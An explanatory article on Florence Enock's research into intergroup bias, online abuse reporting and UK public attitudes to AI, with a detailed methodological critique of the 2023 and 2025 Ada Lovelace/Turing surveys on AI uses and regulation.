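# Florence Enock's surveys of UK public attitudes to AI and online harms

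## Florence Enock's work and how public attitudes are measured

Florence Enock is a social psychologist at the University of Oxford who has run several large surveys with colleagues on how people in the UK experience artificial intelligence (AI) and harmful material online. The best starting point is *How do people feel about AI?* ("the 2023 survey"), which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies working on data and AI, published in June 2023. They had questioned over 4,000 members of the British public in late 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute said one reason for the survey was that people who design rules for AI need to know how the public wants the technology governed, and earlier surveys had left gaps.

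Survey figures can serve that purpose only if the people who answered resemble the people who didn't, and if the questions measured what they were meant to measure. Enock's earlier research on prejudice also concerned the second condition.

### From prejudice to online abuse

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Florence Enock* page, Enock finished a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford in 2018, on the cognitive and neural basis of biases between groups. In a postdoctoral post at the University of York, she worked on dehumanisation, the idea that people see members of other groups as less than human and therefore harm them more readily. She then became a Senior Research Associate in Online Safety at the Turing, and moved to the Oxford Internet Institute in January 2026.

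The York work began with a problem in how psychologists measure dehumanisation. One influential theory, Nick Haslam's "dual model", holds that people dehumanise a group when they deny it distinctively human traits such as civility, rationality or warmth. Researchers tested this by asking participants how far such traits applied to their own group and to another. But nearly all the traits were positive. If someone rates political opponents as less civilised and less rational, researchers can't tell from the ratings whether that person thinks them less human or just dislikes them.

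Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, separated the two explanations by adding unflattering human traits. They first asked 30 people to rate sixty traits on how far each belonged to humans rather than other species. "Corrupt" scored about as high as "cultured". Then, in late 2019, they gave 130 UK residents ten flattering and ten unflattering words, matched for how human they seemed, and asked how typical each was of Brexiters and of Remainers. If people deny human traits to their opponents, opponents should score lower on both lists. Opponents instead scored lower on the flattering words and higher on the unflattering ones, with no significant overall difference between the groups. The pattern held across seven experiments on political opponents, immigrants and criminals.

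This is strong evidence against one way of measuring dehumanisation, but weaker evidence against dehumanisation itself. The same 130 participants also placed their opponents lower on a picture scale running from ape to modern human, though the gap in liking was much bigger. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) extended the argument from traits to emotions in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*. A published reply, *Dehumanization after all*, disputes the 2021 conclusion about traits but grants that the results "seem problematic for trait-based dehumanization research in general". York researchers Bunce, Eggleston and Brennan (2025) later applied the question to a related theory about emotions in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*

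Hate speech connects this research to Enock's later work on online safety. In *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, Enock and Over (2023) examined how calling a group rats or cockroaches affects readers' views of it. In the first of two experiments, 208 people read invented voters' remarks about two fictional political parties. The remarks were hostile to both parties, but only those about one party included animal slurs. Participants were more willing to endorse harm to that party. They also thought its members were nastier people, but not that they had fewer distinctively human qualities. Enock and Over present the result as a finding about how hate speech, including online hate speech, causes harm.

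At the Turing, Enock worked on surveys of online harm, including *Gendered Inequalities in Online Harms* (2024) and *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), which covers AI-made fake images and video. A grant from the British Academy and the Leverhulme Trust funded separate experiments on who reports abuse when they see it. Platforms depend partly on users to flag abusive posts, which works badly if users mainly flag attacks on their own side. In *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025), 1,581 Americans across five experiments read mock comment threads and flagged anything they would normally report. Each thread contained 24 abusive comments and 24 mildly critical ones, aimed at groups such as Democrats or Republicans, or supporters or opponents of vaccination.

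Participants flagged roughly half the abuse (47% to 60%, depending on the experiment) and almost none of the criticism. In every experiment they flagged abuse of their own side more often than abuse of the other side, by between 4 and 12 percentage points. In the political experiment, the gap came from Republicans, who flagged 55% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 42% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats flagged about 46% of each. The gap was smallest in the one experiment that mixed abuse of both sides in a single thread, perhaps because people are fairer when they can compare or because the mixture revealed the purpose of the study. The instructions also warned participants to expect offensive comments and told them how to report them, so people probably report less abuse than this in everyday life.

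### A trial of what chatbots do to their users

Enock's current project concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the team will follow people over several months to find out whether prolonged use of LLMs changes how they see and treat others. People used to a chatbot's speed and knowledge might come to find other people slow and ignorant. A chatbot that always tries to please might make ordinary disagreement harder to tolerate. The team also wants to know whether a chatbot's perceived gender matters, for instance whether regular use of one with a female voice strengthens stereotypes about women. Finally, it will look at whether any change in opinion affects how people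 help or harm others.

The project runs from January to December 2026. Its page lists neither a registration (a public, dated statement of the planned analysis) nor any results.

The design is a longitudinal randomised controlled trial. "Longitudinal" means that researchers measure the same people repeatedly, and "randomised" means that chance decides who gets which treatment. A recent survey shows why both matter. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 adults in December 2025 to rate LLMs from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used LLMs at least weekly gave ratings almost 19 points higher than the rest. Using LLMs may make people like them more, people who already like the idea may be more likely to use them, or a third factor, such as an employer keen on AI, may produce both. The analysis allowed for age, gender,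 education and politics, but it could not allow for factors the survey didn't ask about. If chance decides who uses LLMs, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of using them.

A finished trial by another team suggests what kind of answer to expect. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. A survey could have produced that figure, but the researchers needed a comparison group to find that the advice did not improve people's well-being.

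People drop out of trials that last several months, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. So many people in the UK already use chatbots that it is also hard to find a group that doesn't, and harder to keep its members from starting. A trial can measure the effect of a kind of use, but measuring how common that use is still requires a survey.

### Views in Enock's own name

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) lists Enock and Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute as the speakers at an event on the 2023 survey's findings. Those findings are the work of the whole team. Enock has made fewer statements of her own, mostly short comments to the press when a study came out.

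Enock's comments to the press tend to call for action. In March 2024 she told the news site DIGIT that making everyone feel safe and able to take part online was "essential for an equal society", and more important than ever in a year of so many elections. Two months later, Landi (2024), in *More than 90% of UK public have encountered misinformation online, study says*, quoted her as saying it was "critical that the public are equipped with the right tools" against false content. She wanted people to be encouraged more to take media literacy courses and to have better ways to report misinformation to platforms. The survey behind that comment found that only 3% of respondents had taken such a course. Her case for getting more people to take them also assumes that the courses work, which can't be established by counting attendance.

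Enock has been more tentative about chatbots. The Oxford Internet Institute titled its press release for the 2026 survey *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), although the survey took place only once and there was no earlier figure to compare. In the release, Enock calls the study "an important starting point" and asks for research on when chatbots add to the support people already have and "when they risk replacing important human relationships".

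### Sampling error, weighting and panels

Researchers survey a few thousand people to describe tens of millions. Even a perfectly random sample will miss the true figure by a little. This sampling error arises because chance determines who is picked. Suppose 600 people in a random sample of 1,000 say they worry about AI. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000), or about 3 percentage points, which gives a range of 57% to 63%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. Smaller groups have wider margins. If the sample includes only 100 people over 75, the margin for that group is nearly 10 points.

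Real samples also over-represent some groups, and researchers correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others. Suppose a population is split evenly between younger and older adults, but the sample has 70 younger people and 30 older ones. If 80% of the younger group and 40% of the older group use chatbots, the raw result is 68%. Counting each younger person as 0.71 of a person and each older one as 1.67 restores the even split and lowers the figure to 60%. After weighting, the 100 interviews carry only about as much information as 84 from a balanced sample. Weighting also assumes that the 30 older people who answered are like the older people who did not. If the survey was online and those 30 are all keen internet users, weighting by age gives their answers more influence even though they are not typical of older people.

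How respondents are recruited therefore matters. For a random probability panel, a survey company selects people at random, often from a list of postal addresses, and invites them to join a panel that it can survey repeatedly. The 2023 survey used a panel of this kind. Nobody can volunteer to join, but many of those invited refuse, so some bias remains. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and researchers match a sample of them to the population on a few traits. The communications regulator Ofcom used this method for *Understanding misinformation* (2024), a survey of 4,269 members of the polling company YouGov's online panel. Ofcom set quotas for traits such as age, education and past votes, then weighted the answers by recalled vote and attention to politics.

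The survey by Enock and Margetts shows how much an opt-in panel can affect results. They recruited through Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies for pay, and matched the sample to the UK by age, gender and region. In their survey, 93% of respondents had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey by the pollster Ipsos for the BBC and 40% in the second wave of the Ada Lovelace and Turing study ("the 2025 survey"), whose fieldwork was a year older. Sampling error on the 93% is about one point, so it explains almost none of the gap. Differences in dates and wording explain some of it, but Enock and Margetts point to the panel, since people who join Prolific are comfortable online. They warn that their overall rates of use are unlikely to hold for the UK as a whole.

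The warning should probably apply to attitudes as well as rates of use. In the same data, regular use was the strongest predictor of trusting LLMs and of thinking well of them, so a sample with too many users will also look too favourable. Weekly users made up about 68% of the Prolific sample, against 35% in the Ipsos survey. If 35% is right, and if the 19-point gap in attitudes between weekly users and everyone else holds outside Prolific, a rough correction lowers the average score from 56.7 to about 50.5. That would make the public evenly balanced on LLMs rather than slightly favourable. Figures about users alone are more reliable, such as the 31% of weekly users who turn to LLMs at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, though Prolific's users may not be typical users either.

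The 2025 survey, which Enock did not write, repeated many of the 2023 survey's questions with a new set of people. Comparing the two can show that opinion in the population has changed, if the change is large enough. With a margin of error of 3 points on each survey, the margin on the difference between them is a little over 4. The comparison can't show which people changed their minds. If 40% are worried in both years, it may be that nobody changed their mind, or that everyone who was worried stopped worrying while an equal number of others started. The population also changes as some people die and others turn 18. To find out whether individuals have changed their minds, researchers have to survey the same people again.

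## What people in Britain thought of 17 uses of AI

The polling company Kantar collected the answers for the 2023 survey in November and December 2022. It drew a random sample from its standing panel of 24,673 people, and 4,010 adults completed the questionnaire. Most answered online, but 252 did so by phone because they didn't use the internet or preferred to talk. All the respondents lived in England, Scotland or Wales, so the results don't cover Northern Ireland.

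The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* (2023), names eight co-authors. Helen Margetts, the principal investigator, worked with Enock and Miranda Cross at the Turing. Aidan Peppin, Roshni Modhvadia, Anna Colom, Andrew Strait and Octavia Reeve were at the Ada Lovelace Institute. Patrick Sturgis, Katya Kostadintcheva and Oriol Bosch-Jover of the Methodology Department at the London School of Economics (LSE) also made a substantial contribution.

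OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began, and the team had not asked about LLMs. The closest use on their list was an online assistant that answers questions about health. In *How do people feel about AI? Well, it's complicated*, Brian Tarran (2023) called the results a baseline for measuring how the chatbot boom affected opinion. But Enock and Margetts write that surveys from before LLMs became widespread are unlikely to generalise to people's experiences with them.

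### Why the team asked about specific uses

Many people find it hard to say what AI is. In a 2022 government survey, cited in the report on the 2023 survey, only 13% of respondents said they could explain the term fully. If researchers ask whether "AI" is good or bad, one person may be thinking of weapons and another of a phone. In training slides about the data, Modhvadia says earlier surveys covered either AI or automation in general or single uses such as self-driving cars, and presented AI as either helpful or harmful.

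The team instead chose 17 uses and described each one before asking about it. They included some that people may not think of as AI, such as targeted adverts and robotic vacuum cleaners. A later UK government survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, supports this approach. People who had to choose between two applications of AI were influenced more by the application itself than by the risks or benefits attached to it.

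For each use, respondents rated how beneficial it would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it. Two questions distinguish people who expect both large benefits and serious harms from people who don't care, whereas a single scale from good to bad would put both groups in the middle. Enock and Margetts also asked about benefits and risks separately in a 2025 survey on chatbots. They found that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both.

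Each person rated nine of the 17 uses, because asking about all of them would have made the questionnaire too long. Everyone rated face recognition for unlocking phones. Most of the other uses came in pairs, and each person saw one from each pair. For example, they saw either cancer scans or loans, and either welfare claims or job applications. About 2,000 people rated each use other than phone unlocking, which gives a margin of error of a little over 2 percentage points before allowing for weighting. Nobody rated both driverless cars and autonomous weapons, so the data can't show whether the same people dislike both.

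### Awareness, benefit and concern

Nearly everyone had heard of face recognition for unlocking phones (93%) and driverless cars (92%). Only 19% had heard of AI that helps decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Awareness was also low for robotic care assistants (32%) and for AI that assesses cancer risk (34%), job applicants (35%) or borrowers (35%). Enock and her co-authors point out that public services already use some of the less familiar technologies, so people may not know about systems that affect decisions about them.

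The answers about personal experience are hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey, 11% reported some experience of AI in welfare assessment, but a claimant may have no way of knowing whether software assessed the claim. Partly for this reason, the 2025 survey asked about personal experience only for chatbots.

Most people thought AI would be beneficial for assessing cancer risk (88%), border control (87%) and police surveillance (86%). Concern was highest about driverless cars (72%) and autonomous weapons (71%), though the difference between those two is well within sampling error. A majority saw each of 11 uses as beneficial, and a majority was concerned about each of six. The healthcare assistant was the only use in both groups, and welfare assessment was the only one in neither.

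Many of these ratings were first impressions. Only 34% had heard of AI for cancer risk, yet 88% thought it beneficial, so at least 54% approved of something they did not recall hearing of before. What they knew about it probably came from the team's description, and the descriptions differed in how much human involvement they mentioned. Respondents read that the cancer software gives a prediction to a doctor, and that a human carer is on call when a care robot is at work. They read that many welfare claims "will only be considered" once the computer has marked them as eligible. Since people worried a great deal about losing human judgement, this difference may explain some of the gap between the ratings for cancer risk and welfare. The team could have tested this by giving randomly chosen halves of the sample different descriptions of the same use.

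### The reasons people chose

Respondents then picked specific benefits and concerns from lists, choosing as many as they liked. The table shows the most common choices for six uses in the 2023 survey.

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Most chosen benefit | Most chosen concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | 34% | Earlier detection (82%) | Doctors rely on it too heavily (56%) |
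| Assessing job applications | 35% | Faster and easier (49%) | Recruiters rely on it too heavily (64%) |
| Assessing welfare eligibility | 19% | Faster and easier (43%) | Takes less account of individual circumstances (55%) |
| Driverless cars | 92% | Easier travel for people who have difficulty driving (63%) | Unreliable (62%) |
| Robotic care assistants | 32% | Faster and easier care (47%) | Patients miss out on human interaction (78%) |
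| Unlocking phones by face | 93% | Faster (61%) | Difficult for some people to use (41%) |

Some people who thought a use of AI was beneficial still had specific worries about it. For example, 88% of respondents thought using AI to assess cancer risk was beneficial and 56% feared that doctors would rely on it too much, so at least 44% held both views. In addition, 47% worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible if the technology made a mistake.

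Only 13% of people thought recruitment software would be more accurate than human recruiters, and 61% thought it would be less able to take account of individual circumstances. But 41% thought it less likely than recruiters to discriminate, against 19% who thought it more likely. The pattern was similar for loans, welfare, border control and policing. The optimism about discrimination may be misplaced. The 2025 survey cites research that found face recognition less accurate for darker-skinned women, and a report of recruitment software that put women at a disadvantage.

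Lists make answers easy to count, but they also show people ideas they might not have thought of. The team offered a space for other answers and very few people used it, which could mean that the lists were complete or that typing was too much trouble. The options also varied between uses. People could choose overreliance as a concern about cancer scans and recruitment, but not about driverless cars or care robots. They could choose job losses for recruitment but not for cancer scans. Comparisons between uses, and claims about the most common worries overall, therefore depend partly on what the team put on each list.

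### The net benefit score

To combine the two ratings, the team turned each into a number from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("very"). They subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating, which gives a score between −3 and +3. Someone who finds a use very beneficial and is somewhat concerned about it scores 3 − 2 = 1. The team then averaged the scores for each use, leaving out "don't know" answers. The appendix to the 2023 survey reverses the subtraction, but the main text and the published scores use the order given here.

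Benefit outweighed concern for 10 uses, with cancer risk assessment scoring highest at 1.58. Concern outweighed benefit for five: driverless cars, autonomous weapons, job applications, and targeted adverts for products and for political parties. The remaining two, welfare assessment and the healthcare assistant, both scored 0.04, which the authors treat as balanced.

The count of 10 out of 17 depends on which uses the team chose, so it doesn't measure opinion of AI as a whole. If the team had asked about two more kinds of advertising instead of vacuum cleaners and climate simulations, the count would probably have been 8, with no change in public opinion.

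A score near zero is also hard to interpret, because groups with very different views can have the same average. Here are three invented groups of 100 people, each with an average of exactly 0.04.

| Invented group | Answers | Average benefit | Average concern | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 96 people give benefit 1 and concern 1; 4 give benefit 2 and concern 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
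| Mixed feelings | 96 people give benefit 3 and concern 3; 4 give benefit 3 and concern 2 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| Two camps | 51 people give benefit 3 and concern 1; 49 give benefit 1 and concern 3 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 |

A government planning to use AI in welfare would want to know which of these groups it faced. In the first, it could probably go ahead without much protest. In the second, people both want and fear the system, so safeguards might win them over. In the third, almost half the public is against it.

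The authors call the two balanced uses "more divisive", but an average can't show whether people were divided. The separate ratings suggest that the two uses averaged 0.04 for different reasons. Majorities found the healthcare assistant both beneficial and concerning, so some people must have had mixed feelings. For welfare assessment, fewer than half saw a benefit and 44% were concerned, which looks more like weak opinions, a split between supporters and opponents, or some of each. The raw data are public, so counting how many people gave each combination of answers would show which explanation is right.

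The authors also take the small number of "don't know" answers about concern as a sign of "little ambivalence or resignation". But people who are ambivalent about a technology, or resigned to it, can easily answer that it is "very beneficial" and that they are "very concerned".

### Who saw more benefit than concern

The team used regression to find out which kinds of people gave higher net benefit scores. A regression estimates how much the score differs between, for example, graduates and non-graduates who are alike on everything else in the model. The team ran one for each use of AI, with the same ten characteristics: age, sex, education, social class, awareness of the use, experience of it, interest in technology, how informed people felt about technology, digital skills, and comfort with technology.

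Comfort was the only characteristic that predicted a higher score for all 17 uses. However, the team measured comfort with seven questions, including whether new technologies make life better or worse and whether they make society better or worse. People who think technology improves society will tend to think that particular technologies are beneficial, so part of the link comes from how the team measured comfort.

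Graduates were more critical of most uses, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They were more positive about autonomous weapons. People aged 65 and over were more positive about cancer risk assessment and all three kinds of face recognition, but more negative about driverless cars, targeted adverts and AI in recruitment. Men were more positive than women about some uses and more negative about others.

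Testing ten characteristics in each of 17 regressions gives 170 estimates. With the usual 5% threshold, eight or nine of them would look significant by chance even if none of the characteristics mattered. A pattern across many uses, such as the one for graduates, therefore deserves more confidence than a single exception, such as the one for autonomous weapons.

The regressions also left out politics. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, later examined how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI. Enock and Margetts found that people further to the right were slightly more positive about chatbots. They found no difference between graduates and others, so the graduates' scepticism in 2022 may not extend to chatbots. The comparison is loose, however, because Enock and Margetts used an opt-in sample and a different set of characteristics.

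### Whether concern comes from ignorance

*How do people feel about AI?* (2023) concludes that nobody should dismiss public concern as a lack of awareness or understanding, and that raising awareness won't necessarily increase trust.

The regressions give them some support. People who had heard of targeted advertising were more negative about it than people who had not. Those who felt better informed about technology were more critical of face recognition and of adverts for products, and graduates were more critical of most uses. But awareness was associated with a higher net benefit score for cancer risk assessment, healthcare assistants, care robots, vacuum cleaners, autonomous weapons and both kinds of simulation. For these uses, the data are compatible with familiarity reducing worry, though people who like technology may just read more about it.

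None of the measures tests knowledge. "Aware" means having heard of a use, "informed" is people's own assessment, and a degree can be in any subject. The regression also compares graduates only with non-graduates who are equally comfortable with technology. If graduates are more comfortable with technology and this makes them more positive about AI, the comparison leaves out that effect. Graduates as a whole could then be less critical than the results imply, or not critical at all.

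Other evidence is also mixed. The UK government survey found that people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as their self-reported understanding of AI grew. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, reports that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, but sometimes more concerned about particular uses.

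The best evidence for the authors' conclusion that concern about AI doesn't always come from ignorance is the response to targeted adverts for products, and it needs no regression. More people reported experience of these adverts (81%) than of any other use, yet 69% said the adverts invade people's privacy, and concern outweighed benefit. People can dislike something because they have seen plenty of it, but this result doesn't show how much of the concern about unfamiliar uses, such as welfare assessment, would remain if people were better informed. An experiment that informed a randomly chosen half of the respondents could measure that.

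### Ethnic minorities

The sample included 261 Asian and 90 Black respondents. Most uses were shown to only half the sample, so about 45 Black people rated each of these, which gives a margin of error of around 15 points. Modhvadia acknowledges that splitting the questionnaire worsened an existing problem. The authors decided not to report differences between ethnic groups. They do mention signs that Black people might be more worried about discrimination by face recognition, but warn that the numbers are too small to confirm this.

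This gap is especially serious for police face recognition. The 86% who called it beneficial came from a sample that was 88% white, and even such a high overall figure could hide strong opposition in a small group. The 2025 survey team responded by recruiting extra Black and Asian respondents and asking everyone about every use.

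## What people want from AI regulation, and what changed by 2024

The 2023 survey ended with three questions about AI in general: what would make people more comfortable with it, who should make sure it is safe, and how much it matters that someone can explain its decisions. Elsewhere the team had avoided asking about "AI" as a whole, and they list the general wording of these questions as a limitation of their results on regulation. For example, respondents could not say that they wanted strict rules for police cameras but none for vacuum cleaners.

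### Whether the public supports regulation

The team asked which of seven measures, if any, "would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used", and people could choose as many as they liked. The most popular choice was laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses of technology and guide the use of all AI (62%), followed by clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision (59%), keeping personal information secure (56%) and clear explanations of how AI works (54%). No more than 3% said nothing would make them more comfortable.

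The survey report interprets the 62% as showing that most people in Britain "support regulation of AI". But the question was about comfort and listed no drawbacks. Rules might delay a useful medical product or make it more expensive, and people can find rules reassuring without thinking them worth the delay or expense. The option also combined bans on some uses with guidance for all of them, so it could have been chosen both by someone who only wants to ban autonomous weapons and by someone who wants a code of practice for every chatbot.

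The question could also understate support for laws. People who are already comfortable with AI may want laws without expecting to feel more comfortable as a result, and others may want strict laws but still expect to be uncomfortable.

A more direct question produced a similar majority. The 2023 survey cites a March 2023 poll of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Public First, which found 62% in favour of a new government agency to regulate AI models. So most people probably supported some regulation at the time, but this poll is better evidence for that than the comfort question.

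### Regulators or companies

The team then listed seven candidates and asked who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely", allowing up to two choices. An independent regulator came first with 41%, and no other candidate got more than 26%. The 41% isn't directly comparable with Public First's 62%, because Public First's respondents didn't have to choose the new agency over anything else.

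Among 18–24-year-olds, 43% chose the companies developing the technology, compared with 17% of people over 55. Only 25% of the younger group chose a regulator. The authors suggest that young people demand more of developers because they have more experience of technology and its risks.

Young people who say companies should be responsible may still want a regulator to check on them. "Responsible" can mean making a product safe or taking the blame when it isn't, and someone can expect both from companies without wanting them to regulate themselves.

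Respondents as a whole were wary of private companies in public services. For software that assesses welfare claims, 66% were concerned about private companies as producers, 51% about another government body and 42% about universities. For software that assesses cancer risk, 61% were concerned about private companies.

### Explanations and accuracy

The last question was about explainability, meaning how far people can be told why an AI system reached its decision. The team told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how. Respondents then chose one of four statements. Only 10% said accuracy was more important than an explanation. Another 26% wanted an explanation in some circumstances, even if that made decisions less accurate, and 22% always wanted one. The largest group, 31%, said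 humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. This was the most common answer among people aged 45 and over, while younger adults most often wanted an explanation in some circumstances.

Enock and her colleagues conclude that the public values explainability over accuracy. But only three of the four statements people could choose from address that trade-off. Those three assume that a computer decides, and differ over how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. People who chose the fourth, which favours human decisions, may care a lot about explanations, but they may also think humans are more accurate, or object to machines judging people however well anyone can explain the result.

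Excluding people who rejected the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, and those who gave no opinion, leaves 58% of the sample. Of these, about 17% put accuracy first, 45% wanted explanations sometimes and 38% always wanted them. People who chose "sometimes" might still prefer accuracy in most cases, so the safest conclusion is that most people who accepted the trade-off would give up some accuracy in some circumstances.

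The team didn't specify how much accuracy would be lost or what the decision was about. Someone might accept an unexplained cancer diagnosis if it were more reliable, but want reasons for being turned down for a loan. People who want explanations can still care about errors. DSIT, the UK government's technology department, found in its 2025/26 Public Engagement Survey that 74% of respondents were concerned that information produced by AI might be inaccurate.

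### The second survey

Modhvadia and Tvesha Sippy of the Turing wrote the 2025 survey, with input from Octavia Field Reid and Helen Margetts. Modhvadia's training slides credit Enock on the first survey but not the second.

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) collected the answers between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It invited 5,650 members of its random probability panel, and 3,513 adults from all four UK nations took part. The response rate was 62%, counting only people who had already agreed to join the panel.

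The questionnaire covered eight uses of AI. Six came from the earlier survey: driverless cars, robotic care assistants, police face recognition, and software for assessing cancer risk, loans and welfare claims. The team dropped the earlier survey's other 11 uses and added LLMs and mental health chatbots.

The team also oversampled some groups, recruiting more people from them than their share of the population and correcting for this by weighting. The sample included 1,319 people on low incomes, 962 with few digital skills, 433 Asian people and 198 Black people. The team wanted at least 380 people from each minority ethnic group, but the panel had only 353 Black members, all of whom were invited. The team thinks people with few digital skills remain underrepresented, because the panel held little information that could identify them.

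### What changed between the surveys

| Result | Late 2022 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable | 62% | 72% |
| Procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable | 59% | 65% |
| Concerned about AI in welfare assessment | 44% | 59% |
| Concerned about driverless cars | 72% | 75% |
| Think police face recognition beneficial | 86% | 91% |
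| Think cancer risk assessment beneficial | 88% | 86% |
| Net benefit score, police face recognition | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Net benefit score, cancer risk assessment | 1.58 | 1.34 |

Views of the benefits changed little between 2022 and 2024, but concern grew. In 2022, benefit outweighed concern for five of the six uses covered in both surveys, though only barely for welfare assessment. By 2024 it did so for only three, because concern had overtaken benefit for care robots and welfare assessment. Of the two new uses, LLMs had a net benefit score of 0.38 and mental health chatbots had a score of −0.56.

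The team also asked new questions about control over AI. Of the respondents, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, and 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Half felt that current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did.

The largest majority, 88%, said it mattered that public authorities, rather than companies alone, could halt an AI product that might seriously harm people. The researchers chose this power and three others because all four might matter for a future AI bill. But it is hard to object to stopping a product already described in the question as seriously harmful. Decisions would be harder for products whose harm is uncertain, or which also do a lot of good.

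### Whether opinion really changed

The report on the second survey calls its comparisons "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time". The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), omits this warning and reports that concern rose for all six repeated uses. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* says it rose for five, all except driverless cars. The 3-point rise for driverless cars could easily be chance, because it is close to the margin of error (about 2.4 points before allowing for weighting).

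Sampling error can't explain the rise from 62% to 72% for laws and regulations, because the margin on that difference is only about 2 points. But the survey also changed. The second one included Northern Ireland, which is too small to matter much here. Its definition of AI now mentioned systems that generate text, images, music or videos, which may have brought different products to mind. The list of measures grew from seven to eight, although the option about laws kept its wording.

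The new panel is a bigger problem. NatCen recruits its members from people who took part in earlier random probability surveys, such as the British Social Attitudes survey, and they may answer differently from members of Kantar's panel. Some results suggest that they chose more options from lists. The share who saw faster decisions as a benefit of AI in welfare rose from 43% to 52%, and the share who thought cancer software would reduce human error rose from 53% to 64%, even though overall ratings of benefit barely moved. If they did choose more options, that would also increase the figure for laws. In 2022 the average respondent chose about 3.7 of the seven measures. A much higher average in the 2024 raw data would suggest that part of the 10-point rise came from the change of panel, not a change in opinion.

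The rise in concern about welfare assessment is more convincing. Each person gave one rating on a scale, so a habit of ticking more boxes can't have affected it. If NatCen's panel members were just more anxious about technology in general, concern about driverless cars should also have risen by much more than 3 points, though it had less room to rise. Probably either public opinion about welfare assessment in particular changed, or the team presented it differently.

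#### Responsibility

In the second survey, 58% said an independent regulator should be most responsible for safety, up from 41% in 2022, and 58% said the companies developing AI should be. But this time respondents could almost certainly choose more than two options, which would raise the shares even if nobody had changed their mind. With a limit of two, the percentages could add up to no more than 200. Regulators, companies, international standards bodies and a committee with citizen involvement add up to about 182, which would leave 18 for the government, scientists and organisations that use AI. In 2022, each of those three had at least 16%.

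In the 2025 survey, 58% of respondents said a regulator should be responsible and 58% said companies should be. The survey's summary wrongly reports this as 58% believing that "both" should be responsible, when the share who chose both could be as low as 16%.

As in 2022, younger people favoured companies and older people favoured regulators. The second survey included 1,090 people aged 18 to 44, enough to compare them with older people. But only 73 were aged 18 to 24, which gives a margin of error of at least 11 points for that group, so the survey is weak evidence on whether the youngest adults still differ as sharply from everyone else.

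#### Explainability

The report on the 2024 survey describes little change in preferences for explanations over accuracy. The share who put accuracy first fell only from 10% to 8%, but the combined share who chose "always explain" or "humans decide" rose from 53% to 62%. That is almost as large as the rise in support for laws, which the press release presents as growing public demand. About two-thirds of the increase came from people who wanted humans to decide, who went from 31% to 37%. (NatCen also gives 31% for 2024, probably because it carried over the earlier figure.) If the change is real, it seems to reflect growing resistance to automated decisions more than growing demand for explanations.

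### Differences between groups

Oversampling allowed the 2024 survey to report results by ethnic group, which the first survey could not do. In 2024, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. The difference is clear even with a margin of error of about 7 points for Black respondents.

Four in five Black and Asian people thought LLMs were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. After the team allowed for income, education and other characteristics, Asian people had higher net benefit scores for most uses. The press release therefore overstates the findings when it says that underrepresented groups were more concerned about AI and saw less benefit in it.

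Attitudes differed more consistently by income. People on low incomes had lower net benefit scores for most uses, even when compared with people of similar age, education and digital skills. For example, 48% of them thought care robots would be beneficial, against 55% of the public as a whole. But slightly fewer of them were concerned about LLMs (42% against 47%), so their lower scores sometimes reflect lower expectations of benefit rather than more worry.

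Political views made a difference to attitudes towards some uses of AI, but not much to attitudes towards regulation. Sippy and colleagues found that the average score for welfare assessment was −0.6 among the most left-wing third of respondents and 0.2 among the most right-wing third. This is some evidence that, at least by 2024, an average near zero could conceal opposing views. But 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable. Digital skills and income predicted that answer better than politics did.

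### Later polls that name a cost

The Ada Lovelace Institute has since asked about regulation in a way that partly answers the objection to its comfort question. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a poll of 1,928 UK adults from late 2025, in which 89% agreed that companies shouldn't release AI products until they have proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules.

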